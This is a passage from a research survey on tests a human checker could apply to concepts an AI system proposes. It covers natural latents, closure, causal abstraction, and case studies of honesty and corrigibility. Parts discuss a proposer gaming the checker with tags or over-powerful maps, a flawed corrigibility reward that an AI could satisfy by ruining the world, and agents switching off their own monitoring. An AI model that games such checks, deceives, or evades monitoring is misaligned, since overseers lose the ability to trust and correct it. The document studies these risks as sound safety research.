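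Eisenstat proved a version of the agreement theorem for imperfect condensations, but its bounds are useful only under further conditions. *Research directions in condensation* (Eisenstat, 2026) looks for conditions loose enough to hold for interesting data and strict enough to force agreement. One candidate, almost perfect condensation, requires that a large enough group of observables from a latent's scope nearly determines the latent. In his example, the latents are the biases of a collection of dice, and each observable is the sum of rolls from a few of the dice. Enough sums reveal each bias. Eisenstat calls the example artificial and would like better ones.

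When the data is more natural, two good descriptions of it may agree more loosely. In a random walk, for example, each step goes up or down at random, and the observables are the positions at successive times. One person can describe the walk by its position near the middle, then near the middle of each half, and so on. Another can cut the walk at slightly different points. Both descriptions are good, but it takes a few latents from one to roughly determine each latent in the other. A checker who expected two AI systems to report the same concept could mistake this for a disagreement.

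### Running the condensation test

Published experiments have applied the condensation score, but not the natural latent test, to trained language models. Kirchner took a network's activations after short passages of text and extracted features from them in three ways. A sparse autoencoder finds directions of which only a few are active at once. Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the directions in which the activations vary most. Random directions served as a control. Kirchner turned each feature into a yes-or-no latent and set its scope to the word positions with which it correlated.

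On artificial sequences with seven planted concepts, the sparse autoencoder got 86% of the way to the score of the true concepts. Each planted concept was present 15% of the time, and the autoencoder scored best when Kirchner set its latents to be on that often. The autoencoder also did better than PCA on the openings of children's stories, by a smaller margin. PCA scored clearly higher on a task where the hidden concept was a choice among 50 words, because the autoencoder used its few yes-or-no latents on single words. On random passages from the web, no method improved on storing the words whole by more than about 0.1 bits.

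The failure on web text may be due to the choice of observables, which were word positions. The third word of one random passage has little in common with the third word of another, and Kirchner suggests that noun phrases or clauses might work better. More importantly, Kirchner did not test the agreement theorem, which could be done by training two autoencoders from different random starts and comparing their concepts. The experiments show that the score ranks methods sensibly on small problems, but they are not evidence that good condensations of real data agree.

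A checker could run this test without understanding any of the latents. The AI system would supply a program to compute each latent, along with its scope, and the checker would supply the observables. Perhaps the best use would be to score people's existing concepts, add the new one, and see whether the total score falls. She wouldn't need to know the lowest possible score, because it is the same with or without the new concept. But to certify that a set of concepts is nearly perfect, she would need a lower bound on the entropy of the observables. McAllester and Stratos showed that samples can't provide one when the observables are complicated.

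Another obstacle is that the number of scopes doubles with every added observable. Eight observables have 255 possible scopes, and fifty have about 10¹⁵. Like natural latents, condensation also doesn't account for how much computation a latent requires, so a latent with a perfect score may be impossible to compute in practice.

### Closure: a description that predicts itself

Closure conditions describe how a system changes, whereas condensation and natural latents describe how observables relate to one another. Closure conditions apply to a coarse-grained description, which keeps some features of a system's detailed state and ignores the rest. In *Software in the natural world*, Rosas and colleagues (2024) ask when such a description should count as a level of its own, as software does. A programmer can change a program and predict the result without tracking the electrons in the chip.

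Rosas and colleagues define three kinds of closure, which the review *Emergence* (2025) describes in plain terms. Informational closure means that knowing the details does not improve predictions of the coarse description. Causal closure means that someone can control the system at the coarse level without knowing the details. Computational closure means that the coarse description's ε-machine is a simplified version of the detailed system's ε-machine. An ε-machine is the simplest model that groups together all histories with the same predictions for the future. Rosas and colleagues showed that informational and causal closure are equivalent and stricter than computational closure.

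In the simplest case, only the present state matters for the future. Write X for the detailed state now, Z for the coarse description now, and Z′ for the coarse description at the next moment. Informational closure then requires

I(Z′; X | Z) = 0.

Suppose the two sealed boxes in the earlier example now have a gap between them, and the marble has a 10% chance each minute of passing into the other box, wherever it is. The box it occupies is a closed description. Its next value is uncertain by 0.47 bits, and knowing the marble's exact position doesn't reduce that. Now suppose the marble can pass through only from the half of the box near the gap, with a 20% chance each minute. If it is equally likely to be in either half, knowing its position reduces the uncertainty from 0.47 to 0.36 bits on average, so closure fails by 0.11 bits.

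The formula is a mediation condition because it requires Z to account for everything that the present details reveal about Z′. It has no redundancy condition. In the version with a 10% chance everywhere, the marble's state a minute later leaves 0.47 bits of uncertainty about which box it was in before. The box is therefore a poor natural latent between the two moments, even though it is perfectly closed. This makes closure better suited to concepts whose values change, such as the state of a running program.

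Closure does not require redundancy, so it has no uniqueness theorem like the one for natural latents. A constant is closed because its future value is always known, and the complete detailed state is closed too. If a computer runs two programs that never interact, the state of each is closed, and neither reveals anything about the other. Two AI systems could therefore each propose a closed description and have no concept in common. Passing the test shows that the checker can forecast a concept from its own past values, which is useful even if she doesn't know what it means, but does not show that the concept can be translated into her own. The review *Emergence* also finds it unclear how the three closures relate to novelty, which is what a person wants from a new concept.

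To run the test, the checker needs records of the detailed system over time and a program from the AI system that computes Z. Certification is as hard as it is for mediation in general, except when the coarse description is nearly deterministic. Since

I(Z′; X | Z) ≤ H(Z′ | Z),

a single program that predicts Z′ well from Z is enough to prove that closure nearly holds. This covers many concepts that resemble software. It doesn't cover the marble, whose box is uncertain by 0.47 bits even when closure is perfect.

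### Causal abstraction and interchange interventions

A purely statistical test may miss how the parts of a system produce its behaviour. *Toward a Unified Mathematics of Concepts* (2026) raises a related complaint about information theory, which can measure what a representation preserves but says little about how concepts combine. Causal abstraction starts from a proposed mechanism. A researcher has a detailed system, such as a neural network, and a simpler high-level model, such as a short algorithm. A map τ translates states of the network into states of the algorithm, and a second map ω translates interventions. The algorithm is an abstraction of the network if intervening and then translating always gives the same result as translating and then intervening:

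τ(network after intervention I) = algorithm after intervention ω(I).

The usual experiment is an interchange intervention. Suppose a network sees four objects and has to answer yes if both pairs match or neither does. One possible algorithm checks whether the left pair matches and whether the right pair matches, then compares the results. To test whether the network uses this algorithm, a researcher gives it two cups on the left and a fork and a spoon on the right. Only the left pair matches, so the correct answer is no.

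She then runs the network on a second input, with a cup and a plate on the left, and copies the activations that supposedly represent "the left pair matches". She inserts them into the first run. If the algorithm is right, the network should now behave as if neither pair matched, and answer yes. The interchange intervention accuracy is the share of such swaps in which the network gives the answer the algorithm predicts.

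Nobody needs to understand the concept to run this procedure. The AI system could supply an algorithm with a variable called v7, a map that locates v7 in the network, and a list of predictions. The checker would perform the swaps and count how many predictions were correct. If the algorithm passed, she would learn how changing v7 affects the network, which no amount of passive data can show. But she needs a system that she can open up and run, and the test covers only the interventions she tries.

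The guarantee does not include uniqueness, since researchers have shown that many different algorithms can fit the same network. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) notes that there is also a trivial way to pass, because every circuit is an abstraction of itself. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out that an exact match under interventions does not reveal where the network represents each variable. Researchers who want that information use a stricter definition, constructive abstraction, in which each high-level variable has its own separate group of low-level variables.

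Constructive abstraction is one of several competing definitions. Two papers have tried to unify them using category theory, the branch of mathematics that studies maps between structures. *Causal Abstractions, Categorically Unified* (2025) defines abstraction as a natural transformation, a family of maps that keeps the two routes in the equation above consistent. *Causal and Compositional Abstraction* (2026) builds a different framework with upward, downward and constructive versions, and outlines a more general one for future work. So a checker who plans to accept any concept that is a causal abstraction first has to choose a definition.

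### Perfect scores on untrained networks

The most important choice is which maps to allow. Constructive abstraction lets each variable use only its own neurons, but networks often spread one piece of information over many neurons. Researchers therefore apply a reversible transformation, called an alignment map, to a layer's activations before the swap and undo it afterwards. Most work uses linear maps, which amount to rotations, but the definition of causal abstraction does not require linearity.

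Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that without such a restriction any algorithm for a task is an abstraction of any network that performs the task, under five assumptions:

- The possible inputs are countable, as they are for text.
- Different inputs always produce different activations, in every layer.
- In every layer, some setting of the activations leads to each possible answer.
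- The network has room for every variable in the algorithm, in the right order, with at least one neuron to spare in each layer.
- The network already gives the correct answers.

The proof works because the map can carry out the algorithm's computation itself. Since the activations identify the input, a sufficiently complicated map can look up the value the algorithm's variable should have for that input, write it into one coordinate, and keep the remaining information in the others. When a researcher swaps that coordinate's value, she creates a combination that the network never produced on its own. The reversed map can send this combination to activations that produce the answer the algorithm predicts, and the third assumption ensures that such activations exist. Sutter and colleagues describe this as an extreme form of overfitting.

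They argue that the assumptions are reasonable in practice, and they prove that the second holds almost surely for transformers at the start of training, if one ignores the limited precision of computer arithmetic. The third can fail for some language models in theory, though it seems to hold in practice.

A map that exists in theory might be impossible to learn from data, so Sutter and colleagues trained some maps, starting with a small network for the task with two pairs. With linear maps, the accuracy of the two-pair algorithm dropped sharply in the third layer. Earlier researchers had taken this drop as a sign of where the network kept the information. With a non-linear map, accuracy was nearly perfect in every layer. On an untrained network with random weights, the most complex map still reached over 80%. One algorithm, which copies the first object into a variable, stayed near 50% with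 every map. Further experiments suggested that the non-linear map was too small for this algorithm.

In the second task, a language model should continue a sentence such as "Ann and Bob had a mango, and Bob gave it to" with "Ann". The proposed algorithm has one internal variable, which records whether the names come in the order ABAB or ABBA. Sutter and colleagues tested it on Pythia models, a family of open language models, with 31 million to 410 million parameters. Only the models with 160 million and 410 million parameters learned the task. Yet the non-linear maps reached 100% interchange intervention accuracy on randomly initialised models of every size. On the smaller models, this accuracy was lower after full training than before it.

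These results go beyond the theorem, which assumes that the network can do the task. They also show that a perfect score may mean little. A random network contains no variable for the order of the names in any useful sense, but it preserves enough information about its input for a powerful map to compute the order and produce the right answer.

### Restricting the maps

The test could allow only linear maps. In the largest Pythia model, which began to learn the task around training step 3,000, an eight-layer non-linear map gave nearly perfect scores throughout training, while the linear map's score roughly followed the model's performance. Sutter and colleagues accept this restriction when there is reason to believe that the network represents the feature linearly. But they could not justify their intuition that it does so here, and the linear map's score sometimes exceeded the model's performance.

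Evidence is mixed on whether linear maps are the right choice. Language models represent the days of the week in a circle and numbers along a helix, so a feature may need more than one direction. However, *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) reports no known example of a causal variable that a pretrained large language model represents non-linearly. Neuroscientists similarly use linear maps between brain activity and models, and have criticised them as both too permissive and too strict.

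Linear maps can also find mechanisms that aren't there. *Parasite Features* (2026) reports that some of them connect causally unrelated features in ways that imitate the variable a researcher is looking for. In one experiment, a map that combined a rotation with a further linear step made the gender of a sentence's subject appear to control whether the verb was singular or plural. Pure rotations were safer but failed to recover meaningful representations on tasks that needed more flexibility. Restricting a checker to linear maps therefore reduces the problem but doesn't remove it.

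A better safeguard is to test the map on cases of a different kind from those used to train it. When Sutter and colleagues trained the non-linear map on one set of names and tested it on a completely different set, its accuracy fell to a low level, apparently because it had memorised facts about particular names. This is a strong reply to the theorem, which is about whether a map exists, not whether a learned one will generalise. But the perfect scores on random models had also come from held-out examples, which reused names from the training set. Held-out data is therefore not enough on its own. The checker also has to know which differences between cases matter, and that may take some understanding of the concept.

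She could also penalise complicated maps. Researchers never agreed on how much complexity to allow in probes, which are small models trained to read a variable from a network's activations. Some measured how many bits it takes to describe the probe, and others checked whether the probe could memorise meaningless labels. The untrained networks suggest a simpler control, which is to fit the same kind of map to a network with random weights. If the score is just as high there, it comes from the map rather than from anything the network learned.

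### When the proposer also supplies the map

An AI system that proposes a concept would normally supply the map as well, because nobody else knows where to look for the concept. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (2026) deals with almost exactly this situation. It takes the high-level model and both maps as given, samples interventions, and gives a statistical guarantee on how well they match the network. Because the guarantee applies to the model and maps together, they can receive a valid certificate when the map computes the concept by itself and the network does not compute it at all.

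Closure has the same weakness. Suppose a stopwatch counts seconds and never resets, and a chess program plays against itself by fixed rules and never repeats a state. A map can send each stopwatch reading to the state the program reaches after that many steps. Each state determines the next, so the description is perfectly closed. But the stopwatch isn't playing chess, and everything about chess in the description comes from the map.

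Natural latents are harder to fake in this way, because no program can create information that the observables don't share. For any latent,

H(Λ) ≤ I(X1; X2) + H(Λ | X1) + H(Λ | X2).

If two observables have little in common, only a nearly constant latent can satisfy redundancy, however powerful the program that computes it. Redundancy rules out much less when the observables share a great deal. Suppose X1 and X2 are the activations in two layers of one network as it reads a prompt. If each layer's activations uniquely determine the prompt, as Sutter and colleagues assume, then any concept that a program can compute from the prompt satisfies redundancy exactly, even if the network has random weights and never uses that concept.

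A test for mediation would expose the trick, since the layers remain linked until the latent determines the entire prompt. But a checker can rarely certify mediation from samples. She can instead guard against the trick by choosing observables that share little except what the concept is supposed to explain, such as a model's answers to separate batches of questions. She should also limit the size of the map before she sees it.

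## Do the criteria reach the kinds of concept that alignment research lacks?

In 2023, Lawrence Chan, Leon Lang and Erik Jenner considered something close to this proposal in a long critique of Wentworth's work. If researchers had a clear notion of what makes a definition good, they could check any proposed definition of "agency" or "modularity", and alignment would have a standard for definitions much like the one proofs provide for theorems. They thought this would be very valuable but probably wouldn't work. One obstacle was that many concepts in alignment seem closer to mathematics than to physical things such as trees.

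The standard examples of natural latents are gases, coins, dice and dogs, and what to measure for these is fairly obvious. Alignment researchers want concepts such as agency, honesty and corrigibility (an AI system's willingness to let people correct it or shut it down), for which choosing what to measure takes most of the effort.

### What to measure

*A Test Suite for Concepts* criticizes Wentworth and Lorell for rarely discussing anything as abstract as friendship or loyalty, and proposes a more varied list of examples. Each new piece of the theory would be tried on the whole list, as programmers run a fixed set of small tests on new code. The list begins with balls, a particular ball called Bluey, oranges and a container of gas, continues with dogs and a dog called Fido, and ends with monogamy and consciousness. The post leaves verbs, adjectives and relations such as causality for later,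 and excludes mathematical concepts, such as those of group theory, because they do not refer to physical things.

A checker could use such a list to test whether a criterion gives sensible results on familiar concepts before she trusts it on a strange one. Because the list contains only concepts that people already find useful, it can show whether the criterion rejects good concepts but not whether it accepts bad ones. She would have to add some bad concepts, such as *candid* for a model that often says "honestly".

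The post does not work through its examples, but how well monogamy meets the criteria depends heavily on the choice of observables. If X1 is one partner's behaviour and X2 is the other's, monogamy fails redundancy, because one partner may be faithful while the other is not. If X1 is the couple's behaviour this year and X2 is their behaviour next year, monogamy comes much closer to satisfying redundancy, because either year is good evidence of whether the couple is monogamous.

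Here is one possible choice of observables for each of the alignment concepts, along with something else that could link them:

| Concept | X1 | X2 | Another possible link |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agency | What a system does when someone blocks its usual route to a result | What it does when someone moves the result elsewhere | General capability |
| Honesty | A model's answers when it has a reason to mislead | Its reports on its own work | Knowledge and writing style |
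| Corrigibility | Its response to an order to shut down | Its response when developers change its goals | A habit of agreeing with people |

The last column matters because mediation requires the concept to account for everything that X1 and X2 share.

### Testing honesty on two batches of behaviour

Suppose a researcher draws a language model at random from a large collection. X1 is the model's answers to 500 factual questions that it can answer correctly, asked while it plays a salesman who would gain from a false answer. X2 is its reports on 500 coding tasks, some of them impossible. Λ is whether the model is honest.

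Redundancy is plausible within a single batch. Suppose half the models lie in 5% of their answers and the other half in 30%. In a batch of 500 answers, a model from the first group will tell about 25 lies and a model from the second about 150. These counts typically vary by only 5 lies in the first group and 10 in the second, so one batch is nearly always enough to identify a model's group.

But the coding reports have to reveal the same group. A model with an incentive to mislead a customer might answer honestly and still claim to have finished a program that doesn't work. Suppose the reports also divide the models into two equal groups, and the two divisions match for 80% of models. Reading the reports then leaves 0.72 bits of uncertainty about honesty in the answers. The two batches share only 0.28 bits, so a constant latent, which carries no information about any model, has a smaller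 total error than honesty does. To bring the uncertainty below 0.1 bits, the two divisions would have to match for about 98.7% of models. With less agreement than that, "honest in answers" and "honest about its own work" are better treated as separate concepts.

Mediation is harder to satisfy. Suppose the collection contains 64 models, each with a writing style that anyone could recognise from either batch. The batches then share 6 bits, the information needed to pick out one model from 64. Honesty accounts for at most 1 of these bits, so the mediation error is at least 5 bits, even if the two divisions match perfectly. The exact natural latent here is the model's identity.

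The researcher could remove the style by replacing every answer and report with a mark that records whether it contains a lie. Honesty would then have a good chance of passing. But whoever assigns the marks must first decide what counts as a lie, and that decision contains most of the concept of honesty. A commenter on one of Wentworth and Lorell's earlier posts raised a similar worry about circularity. The commenter said that thermodynamics began with the observation that heat moves things and only later arrived at its abstractions, and that this seemed more natural than starting from "dogs are things" and working backwards.

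The test can still be useful once people have agreed on the marks. For example, an AI system might propose that lies divide into two unfamiliar types and that most models tell only one of them. The checker could test whether the type a model tells can be identified from each batch, and whether that type explains the remaining connection between the batches. The concept would be new, but it would depend on an earlier decision about what counts as a lie.

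### Where one observable ends and another begins

Chan, Lang and Jenner showed that the choice of variables can matter even in simple physics. Suppose two particles are always on the same side of a line, left or right. If X1 and X2 are their positions, either one reveals the side, so the side is a natural latent. A physicist could equally well describe the particles by their centre of mass and the gap between them. The centre of mass still reveals the side, but the gap gives no information about it. If the particles' positions are normally distributed around their usual values with equal variance, the centre of mass and the gap are independent, and only a constant is an exact natural latent.

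Wentworth replied that the universe provides a strongly preferred way to divide things up, because causes act locally. In his view, variables that mix distant patches of space are strange ones to use, but how someone describes the state within each patch makes no difference. Jenner was not convinced, because the centre of mass mixes distant patches and is still a reasonable variable for a physicist to use.

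The reply also gives little help with honesty. A sales conversation and a coding report are not patches of space, so locality doesn't determine whether they should be one observable or two, or whether a third should cover the model's statements about its own reasoning. The checker has to decide this based on what she wants the concept to explain.

Later work has answered some of the other criticisms. In 2023 the theorems mostly concerned infinite limits, and many had only sketched proofs. Wentworth agreed that finite cases were the right ones to study, and the natural latent theorems now cover them, with error bounds and full proofs. He also agreed that the theory ignored how minds encode their concepts. That gap remains, because a latent can satisfy both conditions and still be impossible to compute in practice. The critics also said the theory lacked major experiments, which is still true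 of natural latents. Shallow Review's *Natural abstractions* puts the field at the equivalent of one to ten full-time researchers.

### Structures built from several latents

In *Why Care About Natural Latents?*, Wentworth and Lorell call the natural latent conditions "a fairly low-level tool". They expect everyday concepts, such as cars, rolling and orange-ness, to combine several natural latents, under different conditions, rather than rest on just one. They planned to build these richer structures first and then prove translation guarantees for them.

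Their work on semantics, the study of what words refer to, is a first step. In one simplified model, an agent sorts its observations into clusters and then learns words by matching them to the clusters. Because the agent has already formed the clusters, it needs only a handful of labelled examples to learn the word "dog".

Even this simple model needs two kinds of latent. One is the label of an individual animal, which someone who knows what dogs are like can work out from either its head or its legs. The other is the general description of dogs, which someone who knows which animals are dogs can work out from either of two large groups of dogs. Wentworth and Lorell were trying to express this kind of arrangement, in which each set of latents is natural over its own observables once the other set is known.

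Honesty might have the same structure, with a label for each model and a general description of how honest models behave. The extra latents could also account for the 5 bits left over in the example. Suppose six independent yes-or-no traits, including honesty and terseness, identify each of the 64 models. Given the other five traits, honesty explains everything the batches still share and can be determined from any one batch.

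But the same is true of a contrived trait that a model has when it is either honest and terse or dishonest and wordy. Anyone who knows whether the model is terse or wordy can use this trait to work out whether it is honest, so the trait satisfies the conditional version of the test equally well. Condensation has the same problem with concepts that mix in higher-level information. A richer structure can therefore include more kinds of concept, but the checker has to interpret the structure's parts together.

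### Concepts that depend on values or purposes

A different objection is that no fact about the data could settle the matter for some concepts. One commenter on *A Test Suite for Concepts* groups honesty with "pest", "contamination" and "flourishing", words whose meaning includes a judgement that something is good or bad. A wartime ambush deceives people, but someone who approves of it will hesitate to call it dishonest. The commenter suggests that people say "I'm strategically deceptive, you're dishonest" about the same behaviour.

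The checker could respond by putting human judgements among the observables. X1 and X2 might be two panels' verdicts on the same set of cases. If the panels come from opposite sides of a war, they will probably disagree about particular ambushes. They may well agree about a soldier who waves a white flag and then opens fire, because both sides benefit if surrender remains possible. Another commenter uses this case to separate ordinary deception in a conflict from damage to a means of communication that both sides want to keep. A latent that both panels' verdicts reveal would be less influenced by either side's interests.

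This changes what a pass means, because the latent now describes what people call honest and includes any mistake that both panels share. When a critic of the semantics work listed words that seem to depend on human psychology, Wentworth too largely accepted the objection for value-laden words such as "contaminate". He added that an alien mind might still need such concepts to predict people, but that it would probably have to model much of how people learn.

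AI systems that learn from human writing may come to share people's idea of honesty whether or not it is a natural latent. *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* argues that they will plausibly acquire such concepts early in their development, whereas humans had no concept of genetic fitness while natural selection was shaping them. Learning from human writing doesn't help with a concept that an AI system has just invented, since nobody has written about it.

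Whether an act is dishonest may also depend on who is deceived. One commenter asks whether a person who sets an ant trap is being dishonest. The trap deceives the ants into carrying poison home, but most people wouldn't call it dishonest, presumably because they don't think of themselves as communicating with ants. The commenter worries that honesty makes sense only between agents of similar ability who deal with each other, and that a superintelligent system might see people as people see ants. A test on today's models could not rule this out.

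Other concepts depend on a purpose. Stools, rocking chairs and airplane seats look very different, but one person can sit on any of them. For this reason, a commenter doubts that "chair" is a natural abstraction in the way that "dog" is. The concepts an agent forms also depend on its senses. Alfred Harwood illustrates this in *Abstractions are not Natural* with the example of a colour camera, since a system can hardly form a concept of colour if its observations contain none.

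However, purposes have observable effects. Let X1 be an object's shape and X2 be what people do with it over the next month. The concept "chair" explains much of the connection between them, and an alien with no wish to sit could still use it to predict where people will sit. Wentworth has agreed that an otherwise unnatural concept can become natural when influential agents use it, because other things then depend on it.

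The same could happen to honesty. If developers train models to be honest in every kind of task, the models' honesty in sales talk will match their honesty in coding reports more often, and a concept that fails on one generation of models may pass on the next. Failure therefore doesn't show that the concept was a bad aim.

### Definitions that have no data

The mathematical obstacle that Chan, Lang and Jenner described is more basic. The natural latent conditions are statements about probabilities, and a definition in pure theory involves no probabilities because nothing in a fixed mathematical structure varies. If someone calculates the errors anyway, every variable is a constant, and constants satisfy both conditions perfectly, so the test would pass every definition, good or bad.

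A commenter on their critique asks how the theory can handle the number three. Suppose a rug, a sweater and a bottle of water are on the floor of a room. Nobody can tell from the rug alone that there are three things, so redundancy fails. One could consider many groups of objects instead, but the commenter finds this strange too, because a mind can count almost any three things as a group.

In early 2025, the alignment researcher Thane Ruthenis asked whether mathematics could separate purely theoretical concepts, such as a vector, a market or an agent in game theory, from concepts about real systems, such as trees and human governments. Ruthenis hoped to build an AI system that could reason with theoretical concepts but would have no concept of the real world, and so could not cause trouble there. Philosophers draw a similar distinction between abstract and concrete objects. According to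 the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Abstract Objects*, they agree that numbers are abstract and trees are concrete, but they have no standard account of the difference.

Ruthenis tried several ways to distinguish theoretical concepts from concepts of things like trees. One was that theoretical concepts have short definitions, while locating a tree in the universe takes a vast amount of information. But the two kinds might differ only in degree, with no clear gap between them. Another was that nothing in the universe can change a theoretical concept. But the definition of a tree would also stay the same if every tree were cut down.

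The most promising idea was recurrence, or how many times a concept appears in a full description of the world. The concept of an earthly tree covers all earthly trees and appears once, while the concept of a market appears many times, as an ingredient in descriptions of a shop, a national economy or even some biological systems. Condensation contains a similar idea, since it stores differential equations once for use in questions about both fluids and animal populations. Ruthenis did not have a formal version of recurrence, and a commenter pointed out that nobody could tell which concepts recur without first learning about the real world.

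A checker could use recurrence to obtain data by applying a proposed definition of agency to a sample of bacteria, thermostats, companies and language models, and treating each system's behaviour in two situations as X1 and X2. Chan, Lang and Jenner similarly suggested that a mathematical concept might become a natural abstraction where the world contains instances of it, as with the Fibonacci sequence in nature. The result of the check would depend on the mix of systems in the sample, such as the ratio of thermostats to companies, which someone would have to choose. It also wouldn't cover systems that don't exist yet, which alignment theory is often about.

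### Is corrigibility a natural concept?

Two researchers associated with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute disagree about corrigibility, and which of them is right affects how people should train powerful AI systems. Max Harms thinks developers should make corrigibility a system's only goal. *Corrigibility as a Singular Target for Reliable FMs* (2025) describes that goal as empowering a designated person to guide and correct the system. Harms regards this as a simple, universal idea that accounts for obedience, openness, caution and acceptance of shutdown. *Corrigibility should be an AI's only goal* (2024), which restates the proposal for a wider audience, calls the concept "simple and natural enough" that existing methods could probably train a system to follow it.

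Eliezer Yudkowsky, who helped introduce corrigibility in a 2015 paper, is much more pessimistic. Yet he too suspects that it has a simple core that aliens might also discover if they wanted to build a corrigible AI. He expects that core to be very hard to teach with labelled examples because deference is "anti-natural" for a capable mind. *Simplifying Corrigibility* uses that word for a goal that no ranking of end states can capture. A system that chooses actions only by their end states has a reason to resist any correction that would lead to one it ranks lower.

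The two largely agree that corrigibility is a coherent concept, but disagree about whether capable minds can easily acquire it as a goal. In reply to the point about end states, Harms argues that a system can also care about how events unfold, including whether it keeps the right relationship with the people in charge. Harms also sees a natural pressure inside minds towards something like corrigibility. For example, someone who pursues money for the sake of other goals needs to be able to stop when the pursuit starts to damage those goals.

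A naturality criterion could test the part they mostly agree on. The 2015 paper lists four signs of corrigibility: a system tolerates shutdown, does not deceive or manipulate its programmers, repairs broken safety measures or reports them, and ensures that any successors it builds are also corrigible. If a single simple idea lies behind all four, a system's record on one should predict its record on the others. A checker could use the shutdown tests as X1 and the deception tests as X2, and see whether one latent explains the connection between them.

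The choice of observables affects the result here too. Yudkowsky has suggested that people might prefer a passive system, which would not rebuild a broken shutdown button on its own initiative, whereas Harms thinks only an actively helpful system will be reliably corrigible. If X2 records whether the system rebuilds the button, a passive system will look corrigible in one batch but not in the other. The records must also show more than the outcome, because a system that tried and failed to prevent its shutdown ends up switched off, as does one that accepted it.

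Corrigibility could also pass the test when neither batch provides any information about it. If only 1% of the systems in the sample are corrigible, corrigibility has just 0.08 bits of entropy, so its redundancy error is always below a limit of 0.1 bits. The checker therefore needs a sample with plenty of both corrigible and non-corrigible systems, and if Yudkowsky is right, corrigible ones will be hard to find.

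Experiments can't yet settle the dispute. According to Robert Wiblin's interview with Harms, recorded in October 2025, essentially no empirical work had followed the proposal, and there were no benchmarks or training runs. Harms did offer a formula that rewarded an AI system for a person's power. The reward was how good the outcome would be, by some set of values, if the person acted on those values, minus how good it would be, by the same values, if the person had other values and acted on those.

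In 2025, Harms reported that the formula had a disastrous flaw. An AI system could get a high score by obeying when a person's actions did not match their real values and ruining the world when they did. Ruining the world would raise the score because it would lower only the term that the formula subtracts. Since people's actions usually reflect their values, the system would usually ruin the world. The other researchers who read the work seem to have missed the flaw. Harms withdrew the formula but continued to defend corrigibility as a goal. The natural latent conditions would not have exposed the flaw, because they don't cover what happens when a system tries to maximize a quantity.

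## How could a concept pass the test and still mislead?

A concept can satisfy both natural latent conditions and still be worthless, dangerous or badly named. The observables may share something trivial, the concept may fail in rare cases or under new conditions, or someone may have tried so many concepts that one passed by luck. Each of these problems has a partial safeguard.

### A tag on every file

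Suppose X1 and X2 are two batches of a language model's answers, and the software that saves them writes the weekday on which the model's training began at the top of every file. If the batches have nothing else in common, the weekday is an exact natural latent. It can be read from either batch, and the batches are independent once it is known, so all the errors are zero. Yet the weekday is hardly a better concept than the useless *Tuesday-started*. It passes because Wentworth and Lorell's condition for an exact natural latent allows the shared feature to be anything, including a tag added by software.

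Real batches have plenty in common besides a tag, so the weekday would fail mediation. A serial number that identifies the model would pass because, as in the honesty example, the model's identity accounts for everything the batches share. But the checker would learn nothing from the serial number about how models behave.

Other tags are harder to spot. *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) studied methods for getting accurate answers out of a language model when people can't supply the right answers for training. The task was to pick which of two solutions to a maths problem was correct. The researchers then gave one randomly chosen solution in each pair an irrelevant feature. When the feature was a character in the prompt who agreed with the solution, most methods lost more than 10 percentage points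 of accuracy. Extra punctuation changed most results by less than 5 points, and a different tense by less than 2. None of these methods tests for natural latents, but many of them, like those tests, look for structure in unlabelled data, and an irrelevant feature can provide it.

The best safeguard is for the checker to choose the observables after the AI system has submitted its program. A system that sees the data first can search it for anything the two halves happen to share. The proposal still has to state what kind of measurement the concept applies to, since even a good concept fails on unsuitable observables. But the checker can choose the specific observables herself, collect the two batches with different software, and give the files random tags. If the program's output changes with the tags, she knows the program is using them. She can only randomize the tags she knows about, so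 she could miss a quirk that both batches pick up from the same computer.

### One case in a thousand

Let T be the concept that people want, such as whether an AI agent stayed within its permissions during a task. Suppose T is an exact natural latent, and the proposed concept Λ is the same except that it gives the wrong answer in 1 case in 1,000. The uncertainty about whether a given case is one of the exceptions is

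−0.001 log₂ 0.001 − 0.999 log₂ 0.999 ≈ 0.0100 + 0.0014 ≈ 0.011 bits.

Each observable determines T, so any uncertainty left about Λ comes from the exceptions, and the redundancy error is at most 0.011 bits. The mediation error is at most twice that, because Λ leaves up to 0.011 bits of uncertainty about T and the exceptions may add another link between the observables. Both errors are far below a limit of 0.1 bits. Even a concept that is wrong in 1 case in 180 would be certain to pass the test at that limit.

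If a concept gives the wrong verdict on one task in a thousand, an agent that carries out a million tasks a day would produce a thousand wrong verdicts daily. Those might all concern tasks in which the agent could switch off its own monitoring. The test's average error would not reveal this, because an average gives a rare case little weight however much harm it does.

A larger random sample is an inefficient way to find rare exceptions. If one case in 1,000 is an exception, a sample of 1,000 cases has a 37% chance of containing none. To be 95% confident that exceptions are rarer than one in a million, someone would have to examine about 3 million cases, know the right answer in each, and find no exceptions.

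A worst-case test replaces the average with a maximum. The checker requires the errors to be small within every group of cases that she considers dangerous, however rare the group is. Suppose that 1 task in 500 gives the agent a chance to switch off its monitoring, and that T and Λ in these tasks are like two unrelated tosses of a fair coin. They disagree half the time, which accounts for the 1 case in 1,000. If she tests this group alone, each observable still determines T, so "Mediator Determines Redund" gives

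1 bit = H(T | Λ) ≤ I(X1; X2 | Λ).

The mediation error was at most 0.023 bits over all the tasks, but it is at least 1 bit within the group. The checker can run this test without understanding Λ, but she has to think of the group.

Existing methods also have trouble with rare dangers. In another experiment by Canavan and colleagues, methods had to rank safe sequences of computer commands above malicious ones. When 99% or 100% of the training examples were safe, only one method scored above 0.75, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. That method had learned from a separate, easier task instead of the unbalanced examples. It scored 0.87 with the larger of two language models but 0.67 with the smaller one.

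### Green and grue

In the 1950s, the philosopher Nelson Goodman invented the word "grue". An object is grue if someone examines it before a certain future date and it is green, or if nobody examines it before then and it is blue. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue. People expect emeralds first examined after that date to be green because all the earlier ones were. The same reasoning seems to support expecting them to be grue, and therefore blue.

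A naturality criterion gives no help before the date. The two concepts have the same value in every sample, so they have exactly the same errors. After the date, the result depends on the observables. Suppose half the objects come from before the date and half from after it, and each half contains equal numbers of green and blue objects. X1 and X2 are two chips from one object. In one version, each chip carries a label with the date. "Bleen" is Goodman's word for the opposite of grue, blue before the date and green after it. Here are the errors in bits:

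| Concept | Observables | Mediation error | Uncertainty left by each chip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Green or blue | Chips without dates | 0 | 0 |
| Grue or bleen | Chips without dates | 1 | 1 |
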